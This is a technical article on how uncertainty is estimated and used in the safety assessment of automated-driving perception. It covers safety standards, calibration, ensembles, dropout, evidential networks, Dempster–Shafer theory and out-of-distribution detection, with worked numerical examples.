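# Uncertainty estimation in the safety assessment of automated driving

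## Why safety engineers want to know how uncertain a driving model is

Uncertainty estimation in automated driving is a group of methods that attach a number or a probability distribution to each output of a machine-learning model to show how likely or how large an error is. The outputs are things like "pedestrian, eleven metres ahead" or "that car will turn left". Developers rely on machine learning for them because nobody has managed to write rules by hand for recognising a person in a camera image. However, a learned model returns an answer for every input, in the same format and at the same speed, whether or not the input resembles anything in its training data, so a wrong answer looks exactly like a right one. An uncertainty estimate is useful if it distinguishes the two early enough for an engineer to act months before release, or for the vehicle's own software to act a fraction of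 a second before braking.

### From the sensor to the brakes

Most automated vehicles divide driving into stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene. A detector, usually a neural network, finds the objects in each frame. A tracker links detections across frames, so that boxes in slightly different places a tenth of a second apart count as one pedestrian with a speed and a direction. A predictor extends each track a few seconds into the future, and a planner picks a path and a speed that keep the vehicle clear of the tracked objects. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes this process as a loop of sensing, planning and acting. In its example, automated emergency braking, the sensing stage maintains a model of the surroundings made up of positions, bounding boxes and motion vectors. Its safety condition is EB(S) ⊆ S, which means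 that from any state in a set S of known safe states, the braking manoeuvre EB must lead to a state that is also in S. But the vehicle has only an estimate of its current state, and a proof about S gives little assurance if that estimate is wrong.

A camera detector with two classes, car and pedestrian, outputs a box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each object. In an example with invented numbers, it puts a box around a woman at the kerb on a dry afternoon and classifies her as a pedestrian with a score of 0.94. In heavy rain on the same street, water blurs her outline and the asphalt reflects the headlights. Her score may drop to 0.55, her box may be half a metre too far to the left, or the detector may miss her entirely. It may also classify a reflection as a car with a score of 0.93. Such errors affect later stages of the driving system. For example, a jittering box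 can cause the tracker to estimate the wrong speed, the predictor to forecast that the woman will walk away from the road, and the planner to maintain the car's speed. The planner receives only coordinates, so it can't account for the rain's effect on their reliability unless the system also provides an uncertainty estimate.

Training pushes a driving model's confidence score towards the correct label on the training images, but it does not guarantee that a score of 0.9 means "right nine times in ten" on a new street, so engineers have to check. Suppose an engineer collects 1,000 bounding boxes with a score of 0.9 in clear weather and finds 900 of them correct, then does the same in rain and finds 700. The same score then corresponds to an error rate of 10% in clear weather and 30% in rain, and a planner that treats the two alike runs three times the risk its designers allowed for when it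 rains. A score is called calibrated when the stated confidence matches the observed frequency of correct predictions. Raw scores are calibrated only by chance, unless they are corrected after training.

A class score also doesn't measure whether the box is in the right place, and an object without a box has no score. Rueß and Burton want a confidence level for the position and motion of every relevant object, and another for whether the objects have the right class and whether the model contains "ghosts". Information is also lost when a network passes on only its top answer. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Shafaei, Kugele and Osman, 2018) describes a lane change with another vehicle to the left, aligned so that a collision is improbable but possible. A hard classification discards that small probability, so the planner cannot weigh it against the harm a crash would cause.

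### What more data would fix, and what it would not

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself. If a parked van hides half of a woman at the kerb, more training data will not recover the missing half of the image. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Shafaei and colleagues give the example of a system trained and tested in a country with orderly traffic and then deployed in one with chaotic traffic, or trained on wide four-lane roads and then used on a narrow two-way lane. The images may be sharp, but the model lacks experience that suitable training data could supply.

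The distinction matters because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. Collecting more data is a sensible response to epistemic uncertainty but wastes money when the uncertainty is aleatoric, as with the van. Both kinds can occur together. Rain hides information, which is aleatoric, and rainy recordings may also be scarce in the training set, which is epistemic, so a low score on a wet evening can have either cause or both. A different model or an additional sensor can sometimes remove uncertainty that more training data would not. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, DATE 2020) illustrates this with two planets. An astronomer who tabulates how often each planet appears in each patch of space gets a probability distribution, while one who uses Newton's equations and the starting conditions gets an exact orbit. The planets are the same in both cases,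 so the randomness comes from the choice of model. In a car, adding a radar that rain disturbs less than a camera removes some of the uncertainty that was irreducible with the camera alone.

Gansch and Adee, who work at Bosch, also argue for a third kind, ontological uncertainty, which means not knowing that something relevant exists. They illustrate it with a classifier much like the detector above. Of the objects on the road, 60% are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are objects the classifier has no class for. A car or a pedestrian gets the right label with probability 0.9 and no label with probability 0.045, while an unknown object gets no label with probability 0.7. Unknown objects therefore make up a tenth of the encounters but more than 60% of the cases where an object is present and gets no label. The inputs are made up, and the published probabilities for the unknown object add up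 to only 0.9, so this last figure means little. Still, a rare category can account for most of the misses if the model has no class for it. Most other work treats such objects as a source of epistemic uncertainty and calls them out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in the training data.

### Malfunctions, insufficiencies and the standards

Car makers built their safety engineering around malfunctions. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and how well the driver could control it. Together, these ratings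 give an integrity level from A to D, or the label QM ("quality management") if the risk is too low for any level.

Gansch and Adee describe a malfunction as a deviation from a well-defined specification. The detector that misses the woman in the rain has not malfunctioned in this sense. The processor carried out every multiplication correctly, the weights are the ones that training produced, and the code has no bug. The detector also has no specification to deviate from, since no document lists which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians. Training data take the place of that specification, and Shafaei and colleagues point out that they are incomplete by definition, because they are a subset of what the vehicle could meet. The detector therefore works as built but is not good enough for the situation. Some errors of a learned model are still malfunctions, such as those caused by a memory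 fault that corrupts a weight or a programming mistake that crops the images wrongly. But most are not, because a trained network has a residual error rate on every trip, even when the hardware works correctly.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as SOTIF, deals with hazards from insufficient specification or performance and excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. Two of its terms are used throughout the field. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the developers designed the system. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour, and heavy rain is the standard example. If the ODD includes heavy rain, the detector has to perform well enough in it; otherwise, the vehicle has to recognise when it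 is raining too hard, which is another perception task with errors of its own.

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm analyze a hazard of this sort. A hands-off driving feature is meant only for motorways. The car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but the perception software wrongly places it on the motorway, and the feature offers to take over the steering. The driver accepts, and a miscalculated path takes the car out of its lane and into a collision. Under ISO 26262, the hazard rates QM, which requires no safety measures, because the driver remains responsible for supervision. Under ISO 21448, any hazard with severity and controllability above zero needs a residual-risk assessment, and this one scores two on both. The analysis is on paper and uses no crash data, but it shows how a team could apply only ISO 26262, the older standard, correctly and still drop the hazard from its list.

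ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for components that contain AI. It covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, and it describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 as first editions due for revision.

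UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It covers the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It does not prescribe any technology. The first edition dates from 2020. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the third edition, which added trucks and was still the most recent in June 2026.

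### Seven places for uncertainty to enter

If most errors are insufficiencies, an engineer needs to know where they come from. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) propose treating perception as a form of measurement. The international guide on measurement uncertainty treats accuracy as a qualitative concept, because the true value of a quantity is generally unknowable. Laboratories that follow the guide estimate the spread of values they could reasonably attribute to the quantity. Under Czarnecki and Salay's proposal, detecting a pedestrian is a measurement of the state of the world. Accuracy on a test set is one piece of evidence about the uncertainty of that measurement, and engineers should interpret it alongside the test set's quality and representativeness.

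They describe perception as a triangle whose corners are the concept (what counts as a pedestrian), the real situation, and the sensor data that connect the two. A learned detector needs one such triangle during development, where human labellers link the data to the concept, and another on the road, where the trained model does this instead. They use these triangles to identify seven factors that affect the detector's uncertainty.

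| Factor | In the example of the pedestrian detector | How an engineer can assess it |
|---|---|---|
| F1 Conceptual uncertainty | Does someone on a kick scooter count as a pedestrian? | Expert review; disagreement among labellers |
| F2 Coverage of situations in development | Few recordings of pedestrians in heavy rain at night | Counts of labelled conditions; field data for the cases nobody foresaw |
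| F3 Situation uncertainty | A van hides half of the woman | Distance, occlusion, illumination, clutter |
| F4 Sensor properties | At long range she covers only a few pixels | Studies that vary the sensor and record the change in output |
| F5 Labelling uncertainty | Two labellers draw different boxes around a smeared outline | Comparison of several labellers |
| F6 Model uncertainty | Another network with the same training data gives a different answer | Confidence measures at run time |
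| F7 Operational domain uncertainty | The camera sits at a different angle from the one in the training recordings | Frequency of unfamiliar inputs on the road |

The factors affect one another. A vague concept leaves developers unsure which situations to record and labellers unsure what to mark, and poor coverage of situations makes the model uncertain. For F7, Czarnecki and Salay mention a monitor that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Developers train it on the same data as the detector, and a poor reconstruction on the road suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

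Czarnecki and Salay say that engineers should assess F3, F4, F6 and F7 during operation as well as in development. The other three factors, F1, F2 and F5, should worry anyone who hopes to judge safety from an uncertainty estimate computed in the vehicle. For example, their definition of a pedestrian excludes riders. Suppose the labellers counted people on scooters as riders and consistently left them unmarked, and the detector had no other class for them. The detector would then learn from many clear images that scooter riders are background, and an uncertainty estimate based on the same training would be unlikely to rise when one appeared. The error would be in the concept and the labels, which the model's uncertainty doesn't cover. The framework comes from a position paper without measurements, so it doesn't establish which of the seven factors causes the most harm in practice.

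### What to do about it

Gansch and Adee sort the remedies into four groups, which they adapt from an older classification of remedies for faults:

- Prevention keeps the uncertainty from arising, through simple architectures or a narrower ODD. A car that stays parked in heavy rain has no rain problem.
- Removal finds uncertainty and reduces it, by safety analysis during development and by observing vehicles in the field after release.
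- Tolerance lets the system cope with what remains. Overlapping sensors belong here, and so do models that output their own epistemic uncertainty.
- Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty is left and how much will turn up later, which is what a decision to release the vehicle depends on.

They put prevention first, since it makes further measures unnecessary, but concede that prevention and removal are not enough on open roads. They hold that tolerance can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because developers can only build in what they know. They consider field observation better suited to unknown objects.

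Shafaei and colleagues had earlier proposed comparing each input with the distribution of the training data and switching to a fail-safe mode if the input lies too far from it. Such a monitor needs no list of unknown objects, so it might answer Gansch and Adee, but only if it can detect the unfamiliar inputs that are dangerous. It might miss an overturned trailer that resembles ordinary road surface, yet trigger on a harmless advertising balloon. Experiments would be needed to test this, and neither paper contains any. The proposal also assumes that the fail-safe action, such as slowing down, stopping or handing over to the driver, is known in advance. Rueß and Burton observe that emergency braking has to react faster than any human could, so handing over to the driver would not work for that function.

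### What each stage of development needs from the estimate

Abbaspour and colleagues summarise the AI safety lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 as running from an assurance argument and safety requirements, through data management and model development, to verification, validation and monitoring in operation, with loops back at every point. The word "uncertainty" appears at every stage and refers to a slightly different task at each.

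Engineers writing the requirements have to decide how much uncertainty the vehicle can tolerate about a given fact in a given situation. Czarnecki and Salay contrast minor roughness in the road, which matters only for comfort, with a large pothole, which matters for safety. For each type of scenario, a requirement for the pedestrian detector would state a detection range, a time limit and a bound on uncertainty, which engineers would derive from the crash risk that a wrong decision would cause. No model exists at this point, so the bound is a limit that a future model will have to meet.

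The model must then be designed to output an uncertainty estimate that can be compared with the budget. The estimate should rise when the network is likely to be wrong, with separate values for the object's class and the position of its bounding box, and it must be computed fast enough for a moving car. One widely used approach is an ensemble, in which several networks are trained separately and their disagreement on an input serves as the estimate. Running several networks multiplies the computing load.

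Developers also use uncertainty estimates to select training data. A test fleet records far more than they can afford to label, so they want to know which recordings would improve the model most and what the dataset still lacks. The relevant kind of uncertainty is epistemic. Czarnecki and Salay treat a low-confidence detection of a pedestrian as a sign of a possible weakness, which engineers should diagnose and then address with more data or a different class of model.

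Engineers evaluate an uncertainty estimate by checking whether it is high for wrong outputs and low for correct ones. They also check whether outputs given 90% confidence are correct nine times in ten, and whether this still holds in rain if they tuned the estimate on dry roads. A difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. It makes the detector less accurate, and may also make the uncertainty estimate less reliable as a warning of the detector's errors.

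In operation, a vehicle has no correct answer to check its model's output against, so it has to use the output and its uncertainty estimate to decide whether a detection is good enough to act on. Rueß and Burton describe a braking system that takes further measurements before choosing a manoeuvre when it is uncertain where a nearby car is. In a proof-of-concept example, Abbaspour and colleagues require their motorway feature to compute, at least five times a second, a confidence that the car is inside its operational design domain. If the value falls below 0.80, the system has 100 milliseconds to request a safe state, with an alert to the driver and controlled braking. The choice of 0.80 has to be justified by validation. They would compare the risk observed there with a target, such as no more than one undesired event per million kilometres, and raise the threshold to 0.85 if the system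 missed it. That justification holds only while road conditions resemble those in the tests.

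## How uncertainty estimates are built into perception models

Methods for estimating uncertainty differ most in how many times the network has to run on each image. *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2020) divides them into sampling-free methods, which need one run, and sampling-based methods, which collect several predictions for the same image and measure their spread. Researchers worked out most of the basic ideas between 2016 and 2020. Several driving detectors from 2026 still use those ideas but are designed to get from one run the information that many runs would provide.

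### Scores from a single output

The cheapest estimate is one that the detector computes anyway. Its last layer gives each class i a raw score f_i, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Logits of 2.75 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "car" give the woman at the kerb her dry-weather score of 0.94. An engineer can take the largest p_i as the confidence or compute the entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, which is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Scores of 0.94 and 0.55 give 0.33 and 0.99 bits. With two classes, the maximum and the entropy always rank images in the same order from most to least certain, but with six classes the rankings can differ. The maximum is 0.5 both when two classes get 0.5 each and when one class gets 0.5 and the other five get 0.1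 each, but the entropy is 1 bit in the first case and 2.16 bits in the second.

Both measures add almost no computation. However, softmax divides all the probability among the classes the network knows, so an unknown kind of object can still get a high score for one of them. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues report in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, that networks are often overconfident and that this has worsened as they have become larger and deeper. The usual fix is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2017. Engineers divide every logit by a number T that they fit on held-out data. With T = 1.5, the woman's score drops from 0.94 to 0.86. But the same T is used for every image, and Henne and colleagues point out that the scores lose their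 calibration again on images too unlike the training data. Arnez and colleagues therefore list softmax scores among the methods that capture only aleatoric uncertainty.

### A variance for each coordinate

Softmax says nothing about where the box is. For that, the network can output two numbers for each coordinate, a best estimate μ and a variance σ², and train both with the loss that follows from assuming Gaussian errors:

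L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

Here y is the labelled position. The first term penalises a large error combined with a small variance, and the second penalises a large variance whatever the error. For a given error, the loss is lowest when σ equals the size of that error. If the box centre is 0.5 m off, the loss is −0.19 when σ is 0.5 m, 10.2 when σ is 0.1 m, and 0.94 when σ is 2.5 m, so understating the error fivefold raises the loss far more than overstating it fivefold. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, note that models trained this way tend to overestimate their uncertainty on average, which may be an advantage for safety. Nobody has to label σ, because the network learns it from the size of its own errors on similar images.

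Nix and Weigend described predicted variances in 1994, and Kendall and Gal brought them into computer vision in 2017. Gaussian YOLOv3 (Choi and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to driving. According to the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), the model keeps the layout of YOLOv3, a fast detector, and adds a variance for every box coordinate. Also in 2019, He and colleagues trained a detector by comparing its predicted Gaussian with a ground-truth distribution of zero width. *Difficulty-Aware Label-Guided Denoising for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) builds on this work, using the predicted uncertainty during training to decide how strongly to disturb the labels that a single-camera detector learns to restore.

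*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) still uses predicted variances. It trains one detector on six camera views and another on lidar. Both predict a variance for each of a 3D box's three centre coordinates and for its length, width and height. They model the heading with a von Mises distribution, a bell curve on a circle, because angles wrap around (359° and 1° are only two degrees apart). They also predict the box's velocity but give no variance for it, although a planner would want to know how reliable the estimated speed of a crossing pedestrian is.

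*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) tests a Gaussian 3D detector on KITTI, a public set of driving recordings. The predicted uncertainty and the actual error both tend to grow with distance, as the image shows less detail and fewer lidar points hit the object. They match less closely for individual objects, since occlusion, viewpoint and size also affect the error.

Predicting a variance adds a few outputs to the network and, according to Sicking and colleagues, virtually no computing time. Training the prediction and its variance together typically reduces accuracy somewhat, at least on the training data. More seriously, the network learns the variance from the same data as its other outputs, and Arnez and colleagues warn that the variance estimate can be wrong when an input is noisier than anything in training. The variance may therefore be too small in heavy rain, when the planner should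 receive a large one.

A single Gaussian can also have the wrong shape. If a car at a junction may go left or straight on, the Gaussian's centre may lie between the two paths, where the car is unlikely to go. A mixture density network, which Bishop introduced in 1994, outputs several Gaussians with weights π_i, so that p(y|x) = Σ π_i N(y | μ_i, Σ_i). It needs only one run, and researchers have used it to predict how other road users will move.

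### Several networks and their disagreement

Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. They give similar outputs on images like those in the training set and may diverge elsewhere, so their spread is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Bayesian statistics expresses this as an average over all possible weights w, each weighted by its probability given the training data D:

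p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods approximate it. Early Bayesian neural networks learned a mean and a variance for every weight, which doubled the number of parameters.

In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed a simpler approximation, Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training. The vehicle runs the network T times on the same image, each time with different units off, and takes the mean of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as the uncertainty. This needs no extra memory but T times the computing. It can also produce very little spread. Henne and colleagues saw this in VGG16, a large image classifier, and suspected that the network had learned so many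 redundant paths that switching off some units hardly changed its output.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017. A deep ensemble trains M networks on the same data from different random initial weights and averages their predictions, p(y|x) = (1/M) Σ p(y|x, w_m). In 2020, Arnez and colleagues thought ensembles should become the new standard, but warned that the number of parameters and the running time grow in proportion to M.

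Engineers often combine either method with a predicted variance. Suppose three networks place the woman 10.8, 11.0 and 11.2 m ahead, each with σ = 0.3 m. Engineers count the average predicted variance, 0.09 m², as aleatoric and the variance between the three positions, 0.027 m², as epistemic. Adding the two variances gives a standard deviation of about 0.34 m.

### Splitting the uncertainty about the class

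For class probabilities, entropy can do the same job. The entropy of the average prediction measures the total uncertainty, and the average of the networks' separate entropies measures the aleatoric part. The difference between them is the mutual information, which measures the epistemic part:

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

Suppose three networks give the woman pedestrian probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and three other networks all give 0.5. Both sets have a mean of 0.5, so each has a total entropy of 1 bit. The first three networks have individual entropies of 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65, so their mutual information is about 0.35 bits. The other three each have an entropy of 1 bit, so their mutual information is 0.

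The average alone does not distinguish the two cases. The first suggests that the networks learned different things about images like this one, and more training images might reduce their disagreement. The second may occur because the image lacks necessary information, for example when a van hides half of the person.

### Matching boxes and asking what is uncertain

These calculations assume that every network's output refers to the same thing. Object detectors don't guarantee this, because each one outputs a list of boxes, and the five detectors in an ensemble may output 11, 12, 12, 13 and 14 boxes in different orders. Software has to decide which boxes belong to the woman before it can measure how much the detectors disagree about her.

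Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnsemble*, a study from Mercedes-Benz and two universities, sort all the boxes by confidence and then go through them in turn. A box joins an existing cluster if it has the same class label and overlaps the cluster enough. They measure the overlap as intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and set the limit at 0.7. Otherwise the box starts a new cluster. If a cluster has n boxes from G sets of predictions, the merged confidence is

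c = (min(n, G) / G) · max c_i

If four of five sets contain the woman and the highest score is 0.90, the merged score is 0.72. The merged box is an average that gives more weight to confident boxes. The weighted scatter of the boxes around this average, expressed as a 4 × 4 covariance matrix, describes the uncertainty in position and size. If only the left edge varies between the boxes, her horizontal position and width are both uncertain, and the matrix shows that their errors are correlated.

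The share of sets that contain a box thus bears on whether a detected object exists, the scores on its class, and the scatter of the coordinates on its position and size. Yang and colleagues group existence and class under semantic uncertainty, and position and size under spatial uncertainty.

The matching rule can also make disagreement about an object's class look like doubt about whether the object is there. Boxes with different labels never join the same cluster, so if three sets label the woman a pedestrian and two label her a rider, the output is two weak detections in one place. Rules also differ in how they treat an object that only one set contains. Yang and colleagues keep it at a fifth of its score. Beemelmanns and colleagues, in the version of dropout and ensembles they built for comparison, delete it, which removes false detections but would also remove a pedestrian whom only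 one member had found. No rule helps with an object that every member misses, since there are no boxes to cluster.

Matching is even harder in crowded streets. Beemelmanns and colleagues used nuScenes, a set of urban recordings with ten object classes, including traffic cones and barriers that often stand close together. Their clustering merged neighbouring boxes, and changing the merging strategy, the number of ensemble members and the number of dropout runs did not solve the problem. They note that earlier work used KITTI, with only three classes. A method that separates parked cars well may therefore still fail at roadworks.

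Bird's-eye-view models that label a map of the ground avoid this problem. They divide the area around the car into cells and output a class for each one. A cell covers the same patch of road in every member's output, so the entropy can be split cell by cell. But engineers have to group cells into objects before they can state how uncertain one pedestrian's size is.

### The cost in a vehicle, and cheaper substitutes

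Yang and colleagues also measured how much computation it takes to make several predictions. They started from a DETR-type detector, in which an encoder extracts features from the image and a decoder turns a list of learned vectors, called object queries, into candidate objects. An existing training method, Group DETR, trains five groups of queries and then discards four. GroupEnsemble keeps all five and blocks exchange between them inside the decoder, so each group produces its own complete list of boxes in the same run.

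| Method | Parameters (millions) | Decoder time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 43.17 | 10.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, five predictions in parallel | 43.17 | 18.4 |
| Ensemble of five decoders, one after another | 89.27 | 53.4 |
| GroupEnsemble, five query groups in parallel | 43.48 | 18.4 |

The ensemble's five members share one encoder, which reduces its memory use. Five fully separate networks would need about 216 million parameters. Sharing also limits which errors the members' disagreement can reveal, since an error in the encoder's features reaches all five decoders. The ensemble is slower than it has to be because Yang and colleagues ran its members one after another to save memory. Dropout would be about as slow if they ran it that way. All times were measured on a workstation graphics card and exclude the encoder. If frames arrive every tenth of a second, the ensemble's decoders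 alone would take more than half the interval.

A car maker may not want to retrain a finished network. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study from Huawei, uses the Laplace approximation to estimate uncertainty without retraining. The approximation places a Gaussian around the trained weights, wide in directions where changing them hardly affects the training loss and narrow where it affects the loss a lot. The next step is to turn the uncertainty in the weights into uncertainty about each bounding box. The standard calculation needs several backward passes through the network, which are too slow for a car. The study's method instead draws a fixed number of samples, however many objects are in view, and can process them in parallel.

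Henne and colleagues describe two older shortcuts. The first injects noise into the network and tracks how it grows from layer to layer, as physicists propagate measurement errors. In a single run, it gives results comparable to those of Monte Carlo dropout. The second, distillation, trains one network to reproduce the output of an ensemble. If that network learns only the ensemble's average, it loses the information about how much the members' predictions differ, so a later variant trains it to reproduce the whole spread of predictions.

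### Evidential networks, and whether they measure anything

An evidential network tries to express in one run how much support its prediction has. For K classes it outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities:

α_k = e_k + 1, S = Σ α_k, p_k = α_k / S, u = K / S

With two classes and no evidence, both probabilities are 0.5 and the uncertainty u is 1. With 49 units of evidence for each class, both probabilities are still 0.5, but u is only 0.02. A single network can therefore distinguish no evidence from evenly balanced evidence, which took three networks in the earlier example. The value u has a direct counterpart in Subjective Logic, a calculus for opinions held with partial ignorance. For coordinates, a network using deep evidential regression (Amini et al., 2020) outputs four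 numbers, γ, ν, α and β. The prediction is γ, the aleatoric variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν.

The objection to evidential deep learning is that each training image has one label but no target for how much evidence the network should report, and so none for how uncertain it should be. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) show in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that the losses used in this approach are hard to optimise and that the resulting epistemic uncertainty is relative rather than absolute. Bengs and colleagues, and later Jürgens and colleagues, also prove that the distributions that minimise these losses put all their probability on a single point. In theory, perfect training would therefore remove the epistemic uncertainty even if the network had learned from very few images.

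Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, find the opposite fault, that the epistemic uncertainty learned by existing methods does not disappear even with infinite data. Both findings mean that the uncertainty estimate does not track how much the network has learned. Shen and colleagues conclude that when evidential methods do well in practice, they do so despite measuring uncertainty poorly. Adding a method that accounts for uncertainty about the weights helps, but it brings back the extra computation that evidential networks were meant to avoid.

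Defenders of evidential learning mostly accept the mathematical objections and make weaker claims for the method. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, call it a heuristic rather than an exact measurement and propose corrected definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to clicks on ranked results rather than to driving, takes the same view. To keep the distribution from collapsing to a point, it adds a loss term that rewards spread and stops training early.

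This defence is adequate when only relative values matter, such as when a labelling team decides which of 10,000 images to look at first. But a relative number cannot support a requirement such as "the epistemic standard deviation of the distance stays below 0.5 m", because its value depends partly on when training stopped and on the strength of the extra term.

### Dempster–Shafer theory and a cyclist in the fog

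Evidential networks take their inspiration from Dempster–Shafer theory, which Dempster and Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Ordinary probability has to divide 100% among the individual outcomes. Dempster–Shafer theory can also assign a share, or mass, to a set of outcomes without dividing it further. The belief in an outcome A adds up the masses of all sets that lie inside A, and its plausibility adds up the masses of all sets that overlap A:

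Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over B ⊆ A, Pl(A) = Σ m(B) over B ∩ A ≠ ∅

If "cyclist" has a mass of 0.5, "missed object" has 0.2, and the set of all outcomes has the remaining 0.3, the belief in a cyclist is 0.5, the plausibility is 0.8, and the difference of 0.3 is ignorance.

*Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Patel and Jung, 2025) applies the theory to lidar detection. In the use case, a car drives along a two-lane country road at 60 km/h in rain and patches of fog. It is about to overtake a cyclist travelling at 20 km/h while a truck approaches at 70 km/h. The four possible outcomes are that the detector finds the cyclist, finds the truck, misses an object, or reports one that does not exist. Patel and Jung list eleven sources of uncertainty, from rain intensity to the quality of the training data, and derive masses for them from simulation.

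The sources conflict, and the result depends on the rule used to combine them. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule, which Patel and Jung chose, moves the conflicting part to the set of all outcomes. For example, suppose one source assigns a mass of 0.9 to "cyclist", another assigns 0.9 to "missed object", and each assigns its remaining 0.1 to the set of all outcomes. Dempster's rule puts the probability of a cyclist between 0.47 and 0.53, which suggests that it is known precisely. Yager's rule gives a range from 0.09 to 0.91, which better reflects the contradiction between the sources.

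Patel and Jung rank the sources of uncertainty by the gap between plausibility and belief. Rain intensity, lidar performance and surface type rank high, while fog density and the scattering of lidar signals rank low. A second analysis, of how much belief and plausibility vary, puts scattering and rain intensity at the top. Because scattering ranks low by one measure and high by the other, the ranking is weak guidance on what to fix first. Patel and Jung acknowledge that assigning the masses is subjective, that the conclusions depend on the combination rule, and that their analysis is static. It helps engineers reason about a scenario offline, but does not give a moving car an uncertainty estimate for each bounding box. The theory also requires more computation as the number of outcomes grows, because four outcomes form 15 non-empty sets and ten form 1,023.

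### Distance from the training data

Another way to get epistemic uncertainty from one run is to measure how unfamiliar an input is. Shafaei and colleagues' proposal to compare inputs with the training distribution belongs here. The comparison seldom works well on raw images. Henne and colleagues report that models which estimate the probability density of images are worse at spotting unfamiliar ones than other detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Later methods compare features instead, which are the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. In the simplest version, engineers calculate the mean μ_c and the covariance Σ_c of the features z for each class and then measure the distance

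D² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Beemelmanns and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the object queries of their 3D detectors. After training, they run the detector on the training set and store the 256-number vector of every query that correctly detected an object. For each class, they fit a normalizing flow to these vectors, which is a network that learns a probability density by reshaping a Gaussian. On the road, each candidate object gets a density score that is high if its vector resembles those of correctly detected training objects.

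The density score adjusts the model's other uncertainty estimates rather than serving as an alarm. In temperature scaling, the single temperature T becomes T(z) = T · (1 + γ tanh(s·d)), where d measures how far the density departs from its usual value, s is a learned sensitivity, and γ limits the correction. In an invented example, two queries both have a confidence of 0.94 before scaling. The familiar one might keep T = 1.5, which lowers its confidence to 0.86, while the unfamiliar one gets T = 2, which lowers it to 0.80. The same factor increases the variances of the bounding box.

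The flow takes 9.0 ms for 300 queries on a data-centre graphics card. A simpler mixture of Gaussians takes 0.58 ms and performs almost as well, so it is the more obvious choice for a car. The doubt about Shafaei and colleagues' monitor applies to both methods, since an unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous. Density estimates also provide no information about an object if no query produced a candidate for it.

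### Can the two kinds be separated?

Most of these methods are meant to give separate values for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Sicking and colleagues doubt that the distinction is clear in many real applications, because the training data are a very sparse sample of a very high-dimensional space. With so few similar images in the training data, it is hard to tell whether an image is ambiguous or the network has not learned enough about images like it.

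The formulas always return one value for aleatoric uncertainty and one for epistemic, but these may not match the actual causes. If the training data of the three networks that gave 0.5 included nobody on a kick scooter, all three could give 0.5 for that reason. The mutual information would be 0 and the uncertainty would count as aleatoric, even though training on a few hundred scooter images would remove it. A predicted variance can also mislead, because it is itself unreliable on unfamiliar input. Prior networks, which Malinin and Gales proposed in 2018, try to separate unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. However, their training needs examples of unfamiliar inputs, and no developer can collect a representative sample of everything the training data lacks.

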